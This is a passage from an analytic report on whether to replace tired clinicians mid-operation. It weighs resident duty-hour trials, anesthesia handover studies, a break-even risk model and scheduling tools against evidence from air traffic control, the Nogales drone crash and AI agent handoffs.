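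iCOMPARE (Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education) tested the same choice in 63 internal medicine programs in 2015–2016. Residents there treat patients on medical wards, where a longer shift lets the doctor who admits a patient in the evening stay through the first night. According to the protocol summary, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the main outcome was the change in deaths within 30 days among Medicare patients with certain diagnoses, compared with the year before the trial.

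| | Year before | Trial year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible rules | 12.6% | 12.5% | −0.1 points |
| Standard rules | 12.7% | 12.2% | −0.5 points |

Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, concluded that flexible rules were noninferior to standard rules for patient deaths. The result was only just within the trial's margin of 1 percentage point. The upper limit for the increase under flexible rules was 0.93 points, or one extra death per 108 patients, a harm few hospitals would knowingly accept. The central estimate slightly favored the standard rules, and flexible programs did not meet the noninferiority test for readmissions or long hospital stays. Landrigan and colleagues say the trial was too small for its purpose.

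iCOMPARE may also have changed rest very little. HealthDay (2019) reports that average sleep under flexible rules was noninferior too. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, a systematic review, describes six randomized trials that measured residents' sleep, alertness or fatigue. Three found some benefit from shorter shifts and three found no clear difference. If residents on short shifts are not much better rested, a trial that compares them with residents on long shifts can't show what rest is worth.

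### More sleep and more errors

In ROSTERS (Randomized Order Safety Trial Evaluating Resident-Physician Schedules), residents slept more but made more errors when their shifts were limited to 16 hours. Landrigan and colleagues ran the trial in six American pediatric intensive care units between 2013 and 2017. Each unit used two schedules in random order. One included regular shifts of 24 hours or more, and the other rotated residents through day and night shifts of at most 16 hours. Units had four months to get used to each schedule before eight months of data collection.

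Physician observers followed the residents day and night for a total of more than 72,000 hours, while nurses searched patients' charts. Two other physicians, who did not know which schedule was in use, then classified each suspected error. An error was serious if it harmed the patient or had substantial potential to do so.

| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
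| Work per week | 68.4 hours | 61.9 hours |
| Sleep per week | 49.1 hours | 52.9 hours |
| 24-hour periods with less than 4 hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

After adjustment for the unit and the order of the schedules, residents made 1.53 times as many serious errors on the shorter shifts (1.37 to 1.72). They also did better on tests of alertness while working the shorter shifts, so greater fatigue is unlikely to have caused the extra errors.

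Landrigan and colleagues concluded that the extra handovers probably did not explain the result. The number of patients handed over each evening rose in all six units, but errors became more common in only three. Errors did not clearly change in two units and fell by about three-quarters in the last. With only six units, this is not strong evidence, since some may have been better at handovers, but the researchers found no obvious pattern of that kind.

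### The part played by workload

The shorter shifts left each resident with about 31% more patients. If a hospital hires no more residents, the fall in weekly hours would by itself raise the number of patients per resident by about 10%, because fewer residents are present at any moment. The units also recorded 7% more patient-days under the shorter schedule, which brings the expected rise to roughly 18%. The rest of the increase presumably came from how the hospitals redrew their rosters.

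The units with the most patients per resident at the start had the worst results, and errors fell at the unit with the fewest. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* quotes Charles Czeisler, one of the researchers, as saying that before the change each resident had four or five patients at one unit and ten at another. He thought a 25% increase pushed the residents with ten patients to a breaking point.

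An earlier trial by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. In 2004, they reported that residents at one hospital made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with long shifts than on one without them. (The hospital's press release gives this as "36 percent fewer" on short shifts, but the correct figure is about 26% fewer.) During the short-shift months, each unit had four residents instead of three to keep the workload constant. Safety improved even though handovers increased in that trial too.

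The statistical evidence from ROSTERS itself is weaker. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for workload (patients per resident) as a continuous number, the risk ratio fell from 1.53 to 0.54 (0.35 to 0.85), which would mean that short shifts nearly halved errors. The ratio was 0.74 when they divided workload into quarters and 1.32 when they divided it into thirds. The result probably varies this much because they calculated workload as one average for each unit on each schedule, so the adjustment depends on only 12 numbers.

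The new schedule also caused at least part of the increase in workload, so workload is not an ordinary confounder. The trial's unadjusted results show what happened when these hospitals shortened shifts without enough extra staff. The adjusted analysis is meant to estimate what would have happened with enough staff. The 2004 trial is better evidence on that question, although it took place at only one hospital.

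Overwork among residents may not be the whole explanation either. Errors by everyone else, estimated roughly by subtracting the residents' errors from the total, rose from about 52 to 84 per 1,000 patient-days. That is a 60% increase, compared with 23% for residents before adjustment. Overloaded residents may have passed work to nurses and senior doctors, or failed to catch those colleagues' mistakes. The observers and nurses who first collected the reports also knew which schedule was in use, and may have looked harder for errors during one of them.

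An attending anesthesiologist who covers a colleague's rooms as well as their own takes on a heavier load, while a replacement who stays with one patient does not. A hospital that sends tired attendings home without replacing them could therefore repeat the mistake in ROSTERS by leaving the remaining attendings rested but responsible for too many patients.

### A roster is not a replacement

All three trials changed residents' rosters for months at a time, and none tested replacing a tired clinician in the middle of an operation. The changes affected how much the residents slept, how many patients they had and how often they handed over. Because the results combine these effects, they don't provide separate estimates of the harm of one handover or the benefit of sending one exhausted person home.

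Lost information that does little harm on a ward could also be more dangerous in surgery. Most ward patients don't need a decision within minutes, and the new resident can ask them what happened or call a senior doctor before deciding.

Attendings may also react to fatigue differently from residents. They have more experience, but they are usually older, and fewer people check their work. The American limits on residents' hours do not apply to attending anesthesiologists, so the longest working days in Dixit's study were legal.

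HandiCAP replaced anesthesiologists during operations but did not select those who were tired. No trial has randomly assigned already exhausted anesthesiologists or surgeons to either finish an operation or hand it over.

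## When replacing a tired clinician is worth it

Replacing a tired clinician helps the patient when the handover would add less risk than the clinician would by staying to the end. For example, if the handover would add 2 percentage points of risk and the tired clinician would add 3, replacement lowers the patient's risk by 1 point.

*h* is the harm from lost information and the distraction of the handover, minus the harm avoided when the newcomer catches mistakes, so it can be negative. *f* depends on how the tired clinician compares with the available replacement. At 3 a.m., that replacement may also have been up all night, and *f* is then close to zero however tired the first clinician is.

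### What f and h depend on

*f* depends on how long the clinician has been awake and how much of the operation is left. If, as a rough model, a tired clinician adds a fixed amount of risk for every remaining hour, replacement is worth it only when the remaining time is longer than *h* divided by that hourly amount. All the values in this table are hypothetical.

| Risk added per remaining hour | Break-even time if h is 1 point | Break-even time if h is 3 points |
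|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points (slightly tired) | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 0.5 points | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 point | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 2 points (exhausted) | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |

The model is too simple in two ways. Fatigue gets worse as the operation goes on, so the true break-even times are probably somewhat shorter. Some parts of an operation are also more demanding than others. In the middle of a smooth operation, an anesthesiologist mostly monitors the patient, but has to act quickly while waking the patient, so fatigue in the last half hour may matter more than fatigue in the half hour before it.

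*h* depends on how much the incoming clinician has to learn and how well the outgoing one explains it. Dexter and colleagues cite a study of controlled drugs in which the anesthesia record did not match the pharmacy's count in 5.7% of cases with one clinician and 12.0% of cases with a handover. This suggests clinicians lose track of some doses at a handover, although cases with a handover also tend to be longer and involve more doses.

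The Ontario heart surgery study suggests that *h* is larger in complex operations. In those operations, Louise Sun and colleagues linked handovers to 2.21 times the hazard of death within a year (95% interval 1.61 to 3.02) and 1.85 times the hazard of disabling outcomes within 30 days (1.17 to 2.93). They found neither link in simpler operations. But a tired clinician is presumably also more dangerous in a complex operation, so complexity raises both *h* and *f*, and we can't tell from it which is larger.

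Zou and colleagues write that anesthesiologists avoid handovers more often when surgery is more complex or urgent, but they give no figures. In the Ontario study of major surgery, urgent cases were more common among operations with a handover. Urgent operations often start late and overrun, so clinicians may have the least choice about handing them over.

### Counting fatigue only once

Published estimates of the harm of handovers usually already include any benefit of a rested replacement, so subtracting that benefit from them counts it twice.

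In a trial that randomly assigns patients to a handover or no handover, patients in the handover group bear the added risk *h*. In the other group, the first clinician stays, tired or not, so those patients bear *f*. The difference between the groups, *D*, is therefore *h* minus the average *f*. Because the assignment is random, the clinicians who handed over would have had the same average *f* if they had stayed, so *D* already includes the benefit of replacing them.

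To recover *h*, the reader has to add the average *f* back:

h = D + average f.

For a particular clinician, the effect of replacement is then

h − f = D − (f − average f).

Only the clinician's fatigue beyond the study's average should be subtracted from *D*.

Subtracting *f* from the observed difference instead of from *h* can reverse a decision. The Ontario study of major surgery found a difference of 6.8 points. If this is entirely causal and the average *f* was, hypothetically, 2 points, then *h* is 8.8 points. Replacing a clinician with a hypothetical *f* of 8 points would add 0.8 points of risk, so it would be slightly better to let that person finish. Subtracting 8 from 6.8 gives −1.2, which would wrongly favor replacement.

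Cohort studies complicate this because tired clinicians may be more likely to hand over. The clinicians who stayed would then be less tired than those who left, and a cohort's result includes only the fatigue of those who stayed. If those who stayed were all fully rested, *D* would equal *h*, and subtracting all of a tired clinician's *f* would be correct. The Ontario records do not show how tired anyone was, so the right correction is unknown.

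### The sum with two published figures

The next table gives the break-even value of *f*, which equals *h*, for the Ontario study and HandiCAP, the randomized trial by Meersch and colleagues. The first column is hypothetical, and the other two use each study's composite outcome.

| Assumed average f among clinicians who stayed | Break-even f, Ontario (95% interval) | Break-even f, HandiCAP (95% interval) |
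|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.8 (4.5 to 9.1) | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) |
| 1 point | 7.8 (5.5 to 10.1) | −1.5 (−5.8 to 2.9) |
| 2 points | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.1) | −0.5 (−4.8 to 3.9) |

If the Ontario figure is entirely causal, hardly any clinician is tired enough to be worth replacing. Fatigue would have to raise the patient's risk from 29% to about 36%, and none of the large studies of attendings who had worked long hours or overnight found an average effect nearly that large. But the Ontario figure probably includes a good deal of confounding. If confounding accounts for 5 of the 6.8 points (another hypothetical value), the break-even *f* in the first row falls to 1.8.

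The trial's central estimates are negative, but this is much more likely to be chance than a real benefit from replacing even a fresh anesthesiologist. The upper ends of the intervals are more useful. The first row is probably closest to the truth, since the anesthesiologists in HandiCAP had mostly been on the case for only a few hours. A hospital that wants to be fairly sure of helping the patient would then replace a clinician only if *f* is above about 2 points. This threshold applies only to planned daytime surgery.

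The same calculation for deaths gives opposite answers depending on which handover study is used. In the registry study, mortality was 0.3 percentage points higher when anesthesiologists had worked for at least 16 hours. Using this difference as *f* assumes that fatigue caused it, which may not be true. If the average *f* was zero in both handover studies, the Ontario estimate of a 1.2-point increase in deaths from handovers means that replacement would add 0.9 points, or one extra death per 111 replacements. At the upper end of the trial's interval, an increase of 0.2 points, replacement would prevent one death per 1,000 replacements.

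### How a harmful average can hide a benefit

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a hospital has 1,000 handovers a year and *h* is 3 points for each. Most of the clinicians are leaving because their shift has ended, and a few are exhausted.

| Clinician who hands over | Handovers | f | Effect of replacement (h − f) | Change in bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 800 | 0 points | +3 points | +24 |
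| Tired | 100 | 2 points | +1 point | +1 |
| Exhausted | 100 | 8 points | −5 points | −5 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **1 point** | **+2 points** | **+20** |

An unbiased trial with this mix of clinicians would find that handovers add an average of 2 percentage points of risk, or one bad outcome per 50 handovers. If the hospital then banned all 1,000 handovers a year, it would prevent 20 bad outcomes. If it stopped only the first 900, it would prevent 25, because the last 100 protect patients whose anesthesiologist should have gone home.

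If half of the clinicians were exhausted, handovers would be beneficial on average, even though every handover by a rested clinician still did harm. It is therefore risky to apply one hospital's average to another hospital where clinicians hand over for different reasons.

No study has yet divided handovers in this way. Researchers could partly do so with a database that records how long each outgoing clinician had been on duty. They could then check whether the apparent harm shrinks as that time grows, as the model predicts if fatigue matters.

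### Breaks

A break may offer some of the benefit of a handover with much less permanent loss of information, because the first clinician comes back and still remembers the start of the case. The relief clinician can also spot mistakes. The Vanderbilt researchers found slightly better outcomes with breaks, and the result was a little stronger when they used complications recorded by trained staff (odds ratio 0.855, 95% interval 0.760 to 0.962, as Zou and colleagues report it). Both results may be because clinicians take breaks in operations that are going well.

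Scarlet and Dreesen (2020), in *Should Anesthesiologists and Surgeons Take Breaks During Cases?*, write that anesthesiologists build breaks into the day, usually in the middle of an operation, when the work is mostly monitoring, while surgeons rarely take them. Scarlet and Dreesen, who are surgeons, say that constant physical activity keeps surgeons alert even when it exhausts them, and that patients expect their own surgeon to be there throughout. They have also seen surgeons find an anesthesiologist's break disruptive. That disruption is part of *h*, and a better checklist would not remove it.

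Some evidence supports an alternative for surgeons, the "microbreak", a short pause to rest and stretch without leaving the operating room. In two studies of keyhole surgery, surgeons were physically more comfortable with microbreaks, and operations did not take significantly longer. Scarlet and Dreesen call both studies randomized trials, though the title of one describes it as a cohort study. Neither study measured whether patients did better, and serious complications were too rare to show whether microbreaks help surgeons during a crisis.

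Surgeons can also take longer breaks. The American College of Surgeons' code of conduct generally expects the main surgeon to be in the operating suite or immediately available throughout, but it allows exceptions for breaks during long procedures if the surgeon has discussed any planned absence with the patient beforehand. Since replacing a surgeon is much harder than replacing an anesthesiologist, a planned break seems worth considering in a ten-hour operation.

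However, a break restores attention only temporarily. It does not replace sleep, so a clinician who has been awake for 20 hours will still be tired after a 20-minute coffee break.

### Choosing the moment

There is only weak direct evidence for the common-sense advice to wait for a stable phase of the operation before handing over. In Ontario heart surgery, handovers during or after bypass appeared more harmful than earlier ones. Louise Sun and colleagues also linked these later handovers to more frequent disabling outcomes within 30 days (hazard ratio 1.77, 1.11 to 2.83), but they had to estimate when bypass began.

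Comparing phases of an operation may also understate how much the timing of a handover matters. Clinicians presumably avoid handing over during a hemorrhage, so handovers in a dangerous phase probably happen during its quieter moments. The phase is also only a rough guide to the patient's condition, since a patient can be unstable in the middle of an operation and stable while the surgeon closes the wound.

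Briefly delaying a handover usually adds little risk. If a tired anesthesiologist adds a hypothetical 1 point of risk per hour, a 15-minute wait adds 0.25 points. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the handover itself (*h*) by more than that, which seems likely if the patient is bleeding now and won't be in 15 minutes. Waiting three hours for a better moment would add 3 points, exposing the patient to the fatigue-related risk that the handover was meant to reduce.

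The same reasoning favors finishing a case that is nearly over. With 20 minutes left, the same anesthesiologist would add about 0.3 points by staying. A handover would take five of those minutes, and the newcomer would have to wake a patient they had only just met. The Cleveland researchers found no link between handovers and harm in operations of under an hour, so handing over a short case may not be dangerous, but it has little benefit.

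A tired clinician can leave before the next case begins. Changing staff between patients carries almost none of the risk of a mid-operation handover, because the replacement assesses the next patient from the start. It is also much easier to replace someone before a six-hour operation than four hours into it.

### Rosters that avoid handovers

Dexter and colleagues developed a method for planning anesthesia staffing, using five years of records from one hospital's outpatient surgery center and main operating rooms.

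The first step is to set shift lengths from past finishing times instead of by habit. Suppose one hour of unexpected overtime is as bad as *c* hours of paid idle time. The best planned finishing time is then the time by which work is done on a share *c* ÷ (1 + *c*) of days. That share is 60% if *c* is 1.5, and 80% if the staff hate staying late and *c* is 4.

The second step is to decide where to put the person who is on call to stay late. At the outpatient center, the room with the longest list finished last on only about half of the days, so Dexter and colleagues suggest putting the late person in the room that should finish first. That person is then free by mid-afternoon and can start whichever remaining case looks likely to run latest. If the center allowed no handovers at all, this assignment would reduce unexpected overtime by about 44%.

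A surgeon with one four-hour case and two 90-minute cases should do the long one first. If the day overruns, a different anesthesiologist can start the last short case. Leaving the long case until last may force a handover during it.

These methods suit a center where the average case takes 75 minutes. In the hospital's main operating rooms the average was 188 minutes, and on about a fifth of room-days a single long case or two cases by the same surgeon took more than eight hours. Rearranging the list does not help on those days, so the hospital has to assign the room to someone who expects to stay late and, ideally, starts late.

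Optimization software can evaluate many such choices at once. *Anesthesiologist Scheduling with Handoffs* (Sinha, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that sets when each attending goes home and which rooms each one covers when the length of operations is uncertain. It minimizes a combined penalty for late finishes, handovers and uncovered rooms. For one day with 50 operations and eight anesthesiologists, the model's roster had about 99% fewer expected handovers than the hospital's actual one.

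That figure comes from a simulation and is probably better than the optimized roster would achieve in practice. Sinha and colleagues apparently tested both rosters on the same simulated durations they had used to optimize their own. They also left out urgent cases added during the day, which cause many late finishes.

The model's treatment of fatigue is a bigger problem for this question. The researchers chose the penalty for a handover themselves, mostly setting it at 5 to 15 times the penalty for keeping an anesthesiologist another 15 minutes. At the middle value, the model extends a shift by up to two and a half hours to avoid one handover. Raising the handover penalty reduced handovers by lengthening shifts. But the fourteenth hour of work carries the same penalty as the third, so the model includes *h* and leaves out *f*. An easy correction would be to increase the penalty with each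 hour worked.

Changes of attending became slightly less common after Ochsner Health introduced an AI-driven roster. Sumrall and colleagues estimate that the roster prevented 1,072 handovers over 21 months, and hence 71.5 harmful events and $335,550 in costs. They calculated the harmful events rather than counting them, dividing 1,072 by 15 based on the Ontario result of one extra bad outcome per 15 handovers. They then multiplied the result by an average cost from another study.

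Other published figures give very different answers for the same 1,072 handovers.

| Source of the assumed effect | Bad outcomes prevented |
|---|---|
| Ontario, 6.8 points | 73 |
| Cleveland, 0.4 to 0.8 points | 4 to 9 |
| HandiCAP, upper end of the interval (1.9 points) | 20 |
| HandiCAP, central estimate (−2.5 points) | −27, meaning 27 more |

The Ontario figure is a poor fit for Ochsner, where a resident or nurse anesthetist may stay when the attending changes.

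Handovers fell without any sign that the doctors worked longer. The department designed the roster around an average week of 42.5 hours. Doctors' satisfaction rose from 3.3 to 4.2 out of 5, and the number of refused vacation days fell from 39 in 2018 to 7 in 2020. Sumrall and colleagues do not report how many doctors answered the survey, and the pandemic may have affected vacations. A roster that avoids handovers by matching shifts to operations lowers the patient's risk if *h* is positive and has little downside if it isn't, whereas avoiding handovers by keeping people late may simply replace *h* with *f*.

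### Limit handovers or do them well

In 2018, the Ontario researchers argued that hospitals should limit handovers until someone shows that they are safe. Dexter and colleagues went further a year later, writing that avoiding handovers was the only available way to reduce the harm. The argument is strongest when the doctor can easily stay. If the anesthesiologist is fresh and the operation has half an hour to go, a small inconvenience to the doctor removes a possible risk to the patient.

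The other view is that handovers are acceptable if clinicians do them properly. The results in children from Kannampallil and colleagues fit this view. When Melanie Meersch-Dini presented HandiCAP in 2022, the session's chair, Jannicke Mellin-Olsen, hoped it had taught the audience to give their handovers time and attention, according to ESAIC. Supporters can cite the only randomized evidence. They can also argue that keeping a clinician at work has its own risks, since a rule against handovers leaves some patients dependent on an exhausted doctor.

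Precaution doesn't settle whether to replace a tired clinician, because handing over and continuing with someone who has been awake since yesterday both carry unknown risks. The belief that handovers are safe when done well rests on one moderate-sized trial in planned daytime surgery, and nobody has shown how to predict whether a particular handover will be done well.

In practice the two sides would usually agree. Both would let a rested anesthesiologist finish an operation with 20 minutes left and send home one who can barely stay awake. They disagree mainly about an anesthesiologist who is reasonably alert at the end of a shift, with three hours of surgery left. HandiCAP tested a similar situation, and its results favor letting that person leave if a rested colleague is available and the patient is stable. The trial offers much less guidance for nights and emergencies, and the argument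 for staying is stronger if the replacement would be just as tired.

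## Handing over the supervision of automated systems

People who supervise machines for long periods also have to choose between carrying on while tired and handing over to someone who missed the start. The best figures come from air traffic control, where errors are about as frequent just after a controller takes over as later on. But few controllers stay at the screen for more than two hours, so these figures can't show when to replace someone who has worked all night. Crews of unmanned aircraft also hand over during long flights, but in the 2006 crash near Nogales, Arizona, the mistake came when a pilot moved to another console, not when he took over from a colleague.

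### How a controller takes over

An en route controller directs the aircraft in one sector of airspace between airports. Software tracks the aircraft and warns of conflicts, but the controller still gives the instructions, so supervising automation is only part of the job.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a handover between air traffic controllers a position relief and requires each facility to have a checklist for it. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, describe four steps. First, the incoming controller reads the latest notices and watches the radar screen and the outgoing controller at work. The outgoing controller then gives a spoken briefing, which the facility records, on matters such as aircraft in holding patterns and agreements with other controllers. Next, the incoming controller takes responsibility for the sector. Finally, the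 outgoing controller watches to check that all is well, usually for less than 30 seconds. EUROCONTROL's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2004), a European safety alert, recommends that the outgoing controller stay available for a few minutes.

Bailey and colleagues consider the briefing necessary but not sufficient. The newcomer also has to understand the outgoing controller's plan, for example that a particular aircraft must turn within the next ten minutes. An experienced controller may skip this step and rely on a feel for how the sector usually behaves.

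The official European guidance in *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* treats a handover as extra work. It advises supervisors to divide a busy sector before the handover if the sector will probably need dividing between controllers within ten minutes. It also advises against replacing both of a sector's controllers at once. In surgery, the Emory results on changes of the whole anesthesia team give this advice little support.

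### The first ten minutes and the second hour

An operational error occurs when air traffic control lets aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. For most en route traffic, the minimum is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) covered 154 documents from 45 years and found that a relatively high share of errors occurred in the first 20 minutes after a controller took over. Poor briefings were suspected as the cause, but efforts to improve them did not change the pattern.

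The pattern is misleading because every controller works the first ten minutes of a session, but far fewer work past an hour. In *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, Bailey (2012) obtained the denominator missing from that pattern, the number of controllers still working at each point. He analyzed 1,397,206 sessions and 290 errors at six busy US centers in 2006. The table combines some of his ten-minute intervals.

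| Minutes since taking over | Errors | Ten-minute intervals that controllers began | Errors per 100,000 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 10–60 | 178 | 5,013,324 | 3.6 |
| 60–80 | 41 | 883,143 | 4.6 |
| 80–120 | 17 | 584,561 | 2.9 |

(The other two errors came after two hours.)

The error rate in the first ten minutes after a controller took over was 1.05 times the rate in the next 50 minutes, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.77 to 1.43. Even the upper end would mean only about one extra error per 65,000 handovers.

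Bailey estimated that faulty transfers might explain 14 of the 52 early errors, because the error rate fell between the first and second ten minutes. But he used rates rounded to 0.004% and 0.003%, and the unrounded rates give only four or five errors. He also wrote that a controller has a four in 100,000 chance of an error at each sign-on, but that is the average for a ten-minute interval. The chance over a whole session is about 21 in 100,000.

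The figures are only weak evidence of fatigue. The error rate was higher between 60 and 80 minutes. Bailey thought tiredness might be the cause but warned that the data were insufficient to show it. The rate then fell again, which would be unexpected if controllers were steadily tiring, but only 17 errors came between 80 and 120 minutes, so the later figures are very uncertain. The average session lasted 55 minutes, so few of these controllers can have been tired from that session alone.

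The flat rate could also hide some harm from handovers. According to Bailey and colleagues, controllers mostly replace each other when traffic is light enough to do so safely. If a newcomer makes more mistakes than usual but starts in light traffic, the two effects could cancel out. The 2012 study did not adjust for traffic.

### When investigators blame the briefing

The 2008 study covers 1,965 en route errors from 2001 to 2004. Investigators had marked the briefing as a cause of 455 of them, but Bailey and colleagues could find details of what had gone wrong in only 37 cases. Slightly more than half of the 37 came within ten minutes of the handover, compared with 21% of the 455. Bad briefings could cause early errors, or investigators could be looking harder at a briefing that has just ended.

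The reports suggest that the person receiving the briefing matters as much as the person giving it. For errors in the first ten minutes, they list nine failures to use information from the briefing and five incomplete briefings. These numbers are very small, but a checklist that only reminds the outgoing controller what to mention would not prevent the incoming controller from failing to use that information.

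Of the 74 incident summaries that mentioned a briefing, 13 involved a controller passing part of the work to a colleague, typically because traffic was becoming too heavy for one person. The controller or supervisor had often acted too late, so the briefing was rushed. An error after such a handover may come from the heavy traffic that made it necessary. Studies of surgeon handovers would also have trouble separating the effect of a handover from the effect of the conditions that led to it.

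### The crash near Nogales

In 2006, US Customs and Border Protection typically flew a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft, for 14 hours at a time along the Mexican border, with pilots on the ground taking turns of about two hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the aircraft's crash of April 25, 2006.

According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot had flown from 7 to 9 p.m. and took over again at 3 a.m. He told investigators that the briefing was normal and that nothing about the flight had changed. Soon afterwards his console froze, so he decided to fly from a second, nearly identical console, where a Border Patrol agent had been operating the camera.

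One lever had a different function on each console. Its middle position shut off fuel to the engine on the console flying the aircraft. On the camera console, that position locked the camera's iris, and operators usually left the lever there. The checklist included matching the levers before transferring control, but the pilot said he was in a hurry and did not use it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
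| 3:32:57 a.m. | Control moves to the second console, which cuts off the fuel |
| 3:33:01 | The engine-out warning appears |
| 3:35:03 | The control room loses all data from the aircraft |
| About 3:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The control room used the same warning tone for every fault, and a technician thought it meant that the satellite link had failed. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. He cut the ground link, which should have made the aircraft climb and follow a preset route, but it could not climb without an engine. It then sank out of radio range and crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

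The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly worked out what was wrong. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew did so after a similar mistake in a closely related aircraft.

The NTSB found that the probable causes were the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control room. The pilot had only 27 hours on this model and had approval to fly it only with an instructor present. Contributing factors included repeated, unresolved console freezes, poor maintenance and weak oversight.

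The crash is therefore weak evidence about crew changes. The 3 a.m. handover apparently went well, although this is based on the pilot's own account. The NTSB did not name fatigue as a cause, even though the pilot was more than eight hours into a night shift. The reports also cannot show how often crew changes go wrong, because they cover only one crash and no uneventful flights.

The mistake at Nogales also differs from the usual risk in surgery because moving control to the second console changed what the engine did, whereas a drug pump keeps running at the same rate when a new anesthesiologist arrives. The closest medical equivalent would be moving a patient to a different pump or ventilator, when it would be sensible to compare the settings first, whether or not the clinician also changes. After the crash, engineers proposed a design that blocks the transfer when the levers' positions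 don't match, which would be more reliable than expecting a hurried pilot to remember to check them.

### Robots, remote vehicles and AI agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured handovers between people who supervise surgical robots, remotely operated vehicles or AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own).

The closest measurements of handover concern AI models that take over work from one another. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,039 tasks. Structured notes on the work so far helped every model find the relevant evidence and most models continue the work. The models that were best at finding evidence were not the best at continuing the work. Most checklist studies in hospitals measured only the ability to find evidence.

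Confidence is also a poor test of understanding. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked coding work by AI agents. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, but their success at finding defects varied substantially. An incoming supervisor who feels ready could be wrong in the same way, although the people in this study were not taking over from anyone.

### Comparison with the operating room

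These settings differ from surgery in how much information they record, whether the work can stop during a handover, and how fast a mistake causes harm.

| | What the record contains | Can the work pause? | How fast harm develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Aircraft positions and radio calls, but not the controller's whole plan | No, but supervisors can divide the traffic | Minutes |
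| Unmanned aircraft (Nogales) | Flight data, but not conversations in the control room | Partly, by flying a preset route | Engine failure within seconds, crash within about 17 minutes |
| Surgery | Vital signs and drug doses, but little about the tissue | The surgeon can often stop briefly, but the anesthetic continues | Minutes for a lost airway, days for many complications |

A fuller record would help someone who joins an operation partway through, but it would not be enough. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three commercial systems in which an AI agent passes a customer's conversation to a human employee. Two supply the conversation history and the third can add a summary, but the documentation does not show that anyone tests whether the employee has understood the conversation. An outgoing anesthesiologist could test a newcomer's understanding with little effort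 by asking what they expect to go wrong next.

Pausing for a handover is easiest with automated cars. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a procedure in which the car calls a remote operator while it carries out a "minimal risk maneuver" to reach a safer state. The operator assesses the situation, then chooses how to take over. An anesthesiologist can't stop the anesthetic to brief a colleague, but the surgeon can sometimes stop cutting for a minute or two. This pause would reduce interruptions and make sudden bleeding less likely during the handover, so it seems worth testing.

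Errors are also easier to measure in air traffic control. By the time of these studies, software at en route centers automatically reported when aircraft came too close, often within minutes of the controller's mistake. Hospitals can't detect most complications that quickly, but they could apply Bailey's method to events in the electronic record, such as low blood pressure. They would count these events in each ten-minute interval before and after a handover and divide by the number of patients still in surgery. If the incoming clinician lacked information, the rate should jump at the handover and then fall as they caught up. A rate that was already high before the handover would more likely be due to a difficult operation.

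The controllers' short sessions would not work in anesthesia. An anesthesiologist who stayed for only 55 minutes at a time would need eight handovers during an eight-hour operation. The Cleveland estimate is 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points per handover, so eight would raise the patient's risk by roughly 3 to 6 points, if the estimate is causal and the effects add up. Controllers can change this often partly because aircraft soon leave the sector, and gaps in the incoming controller's knowledge of them then stop mattering. A patient stays for the whole operation, so a detail lost in a handover, such as a breathing tube that was hard to place, can still matter hours later.
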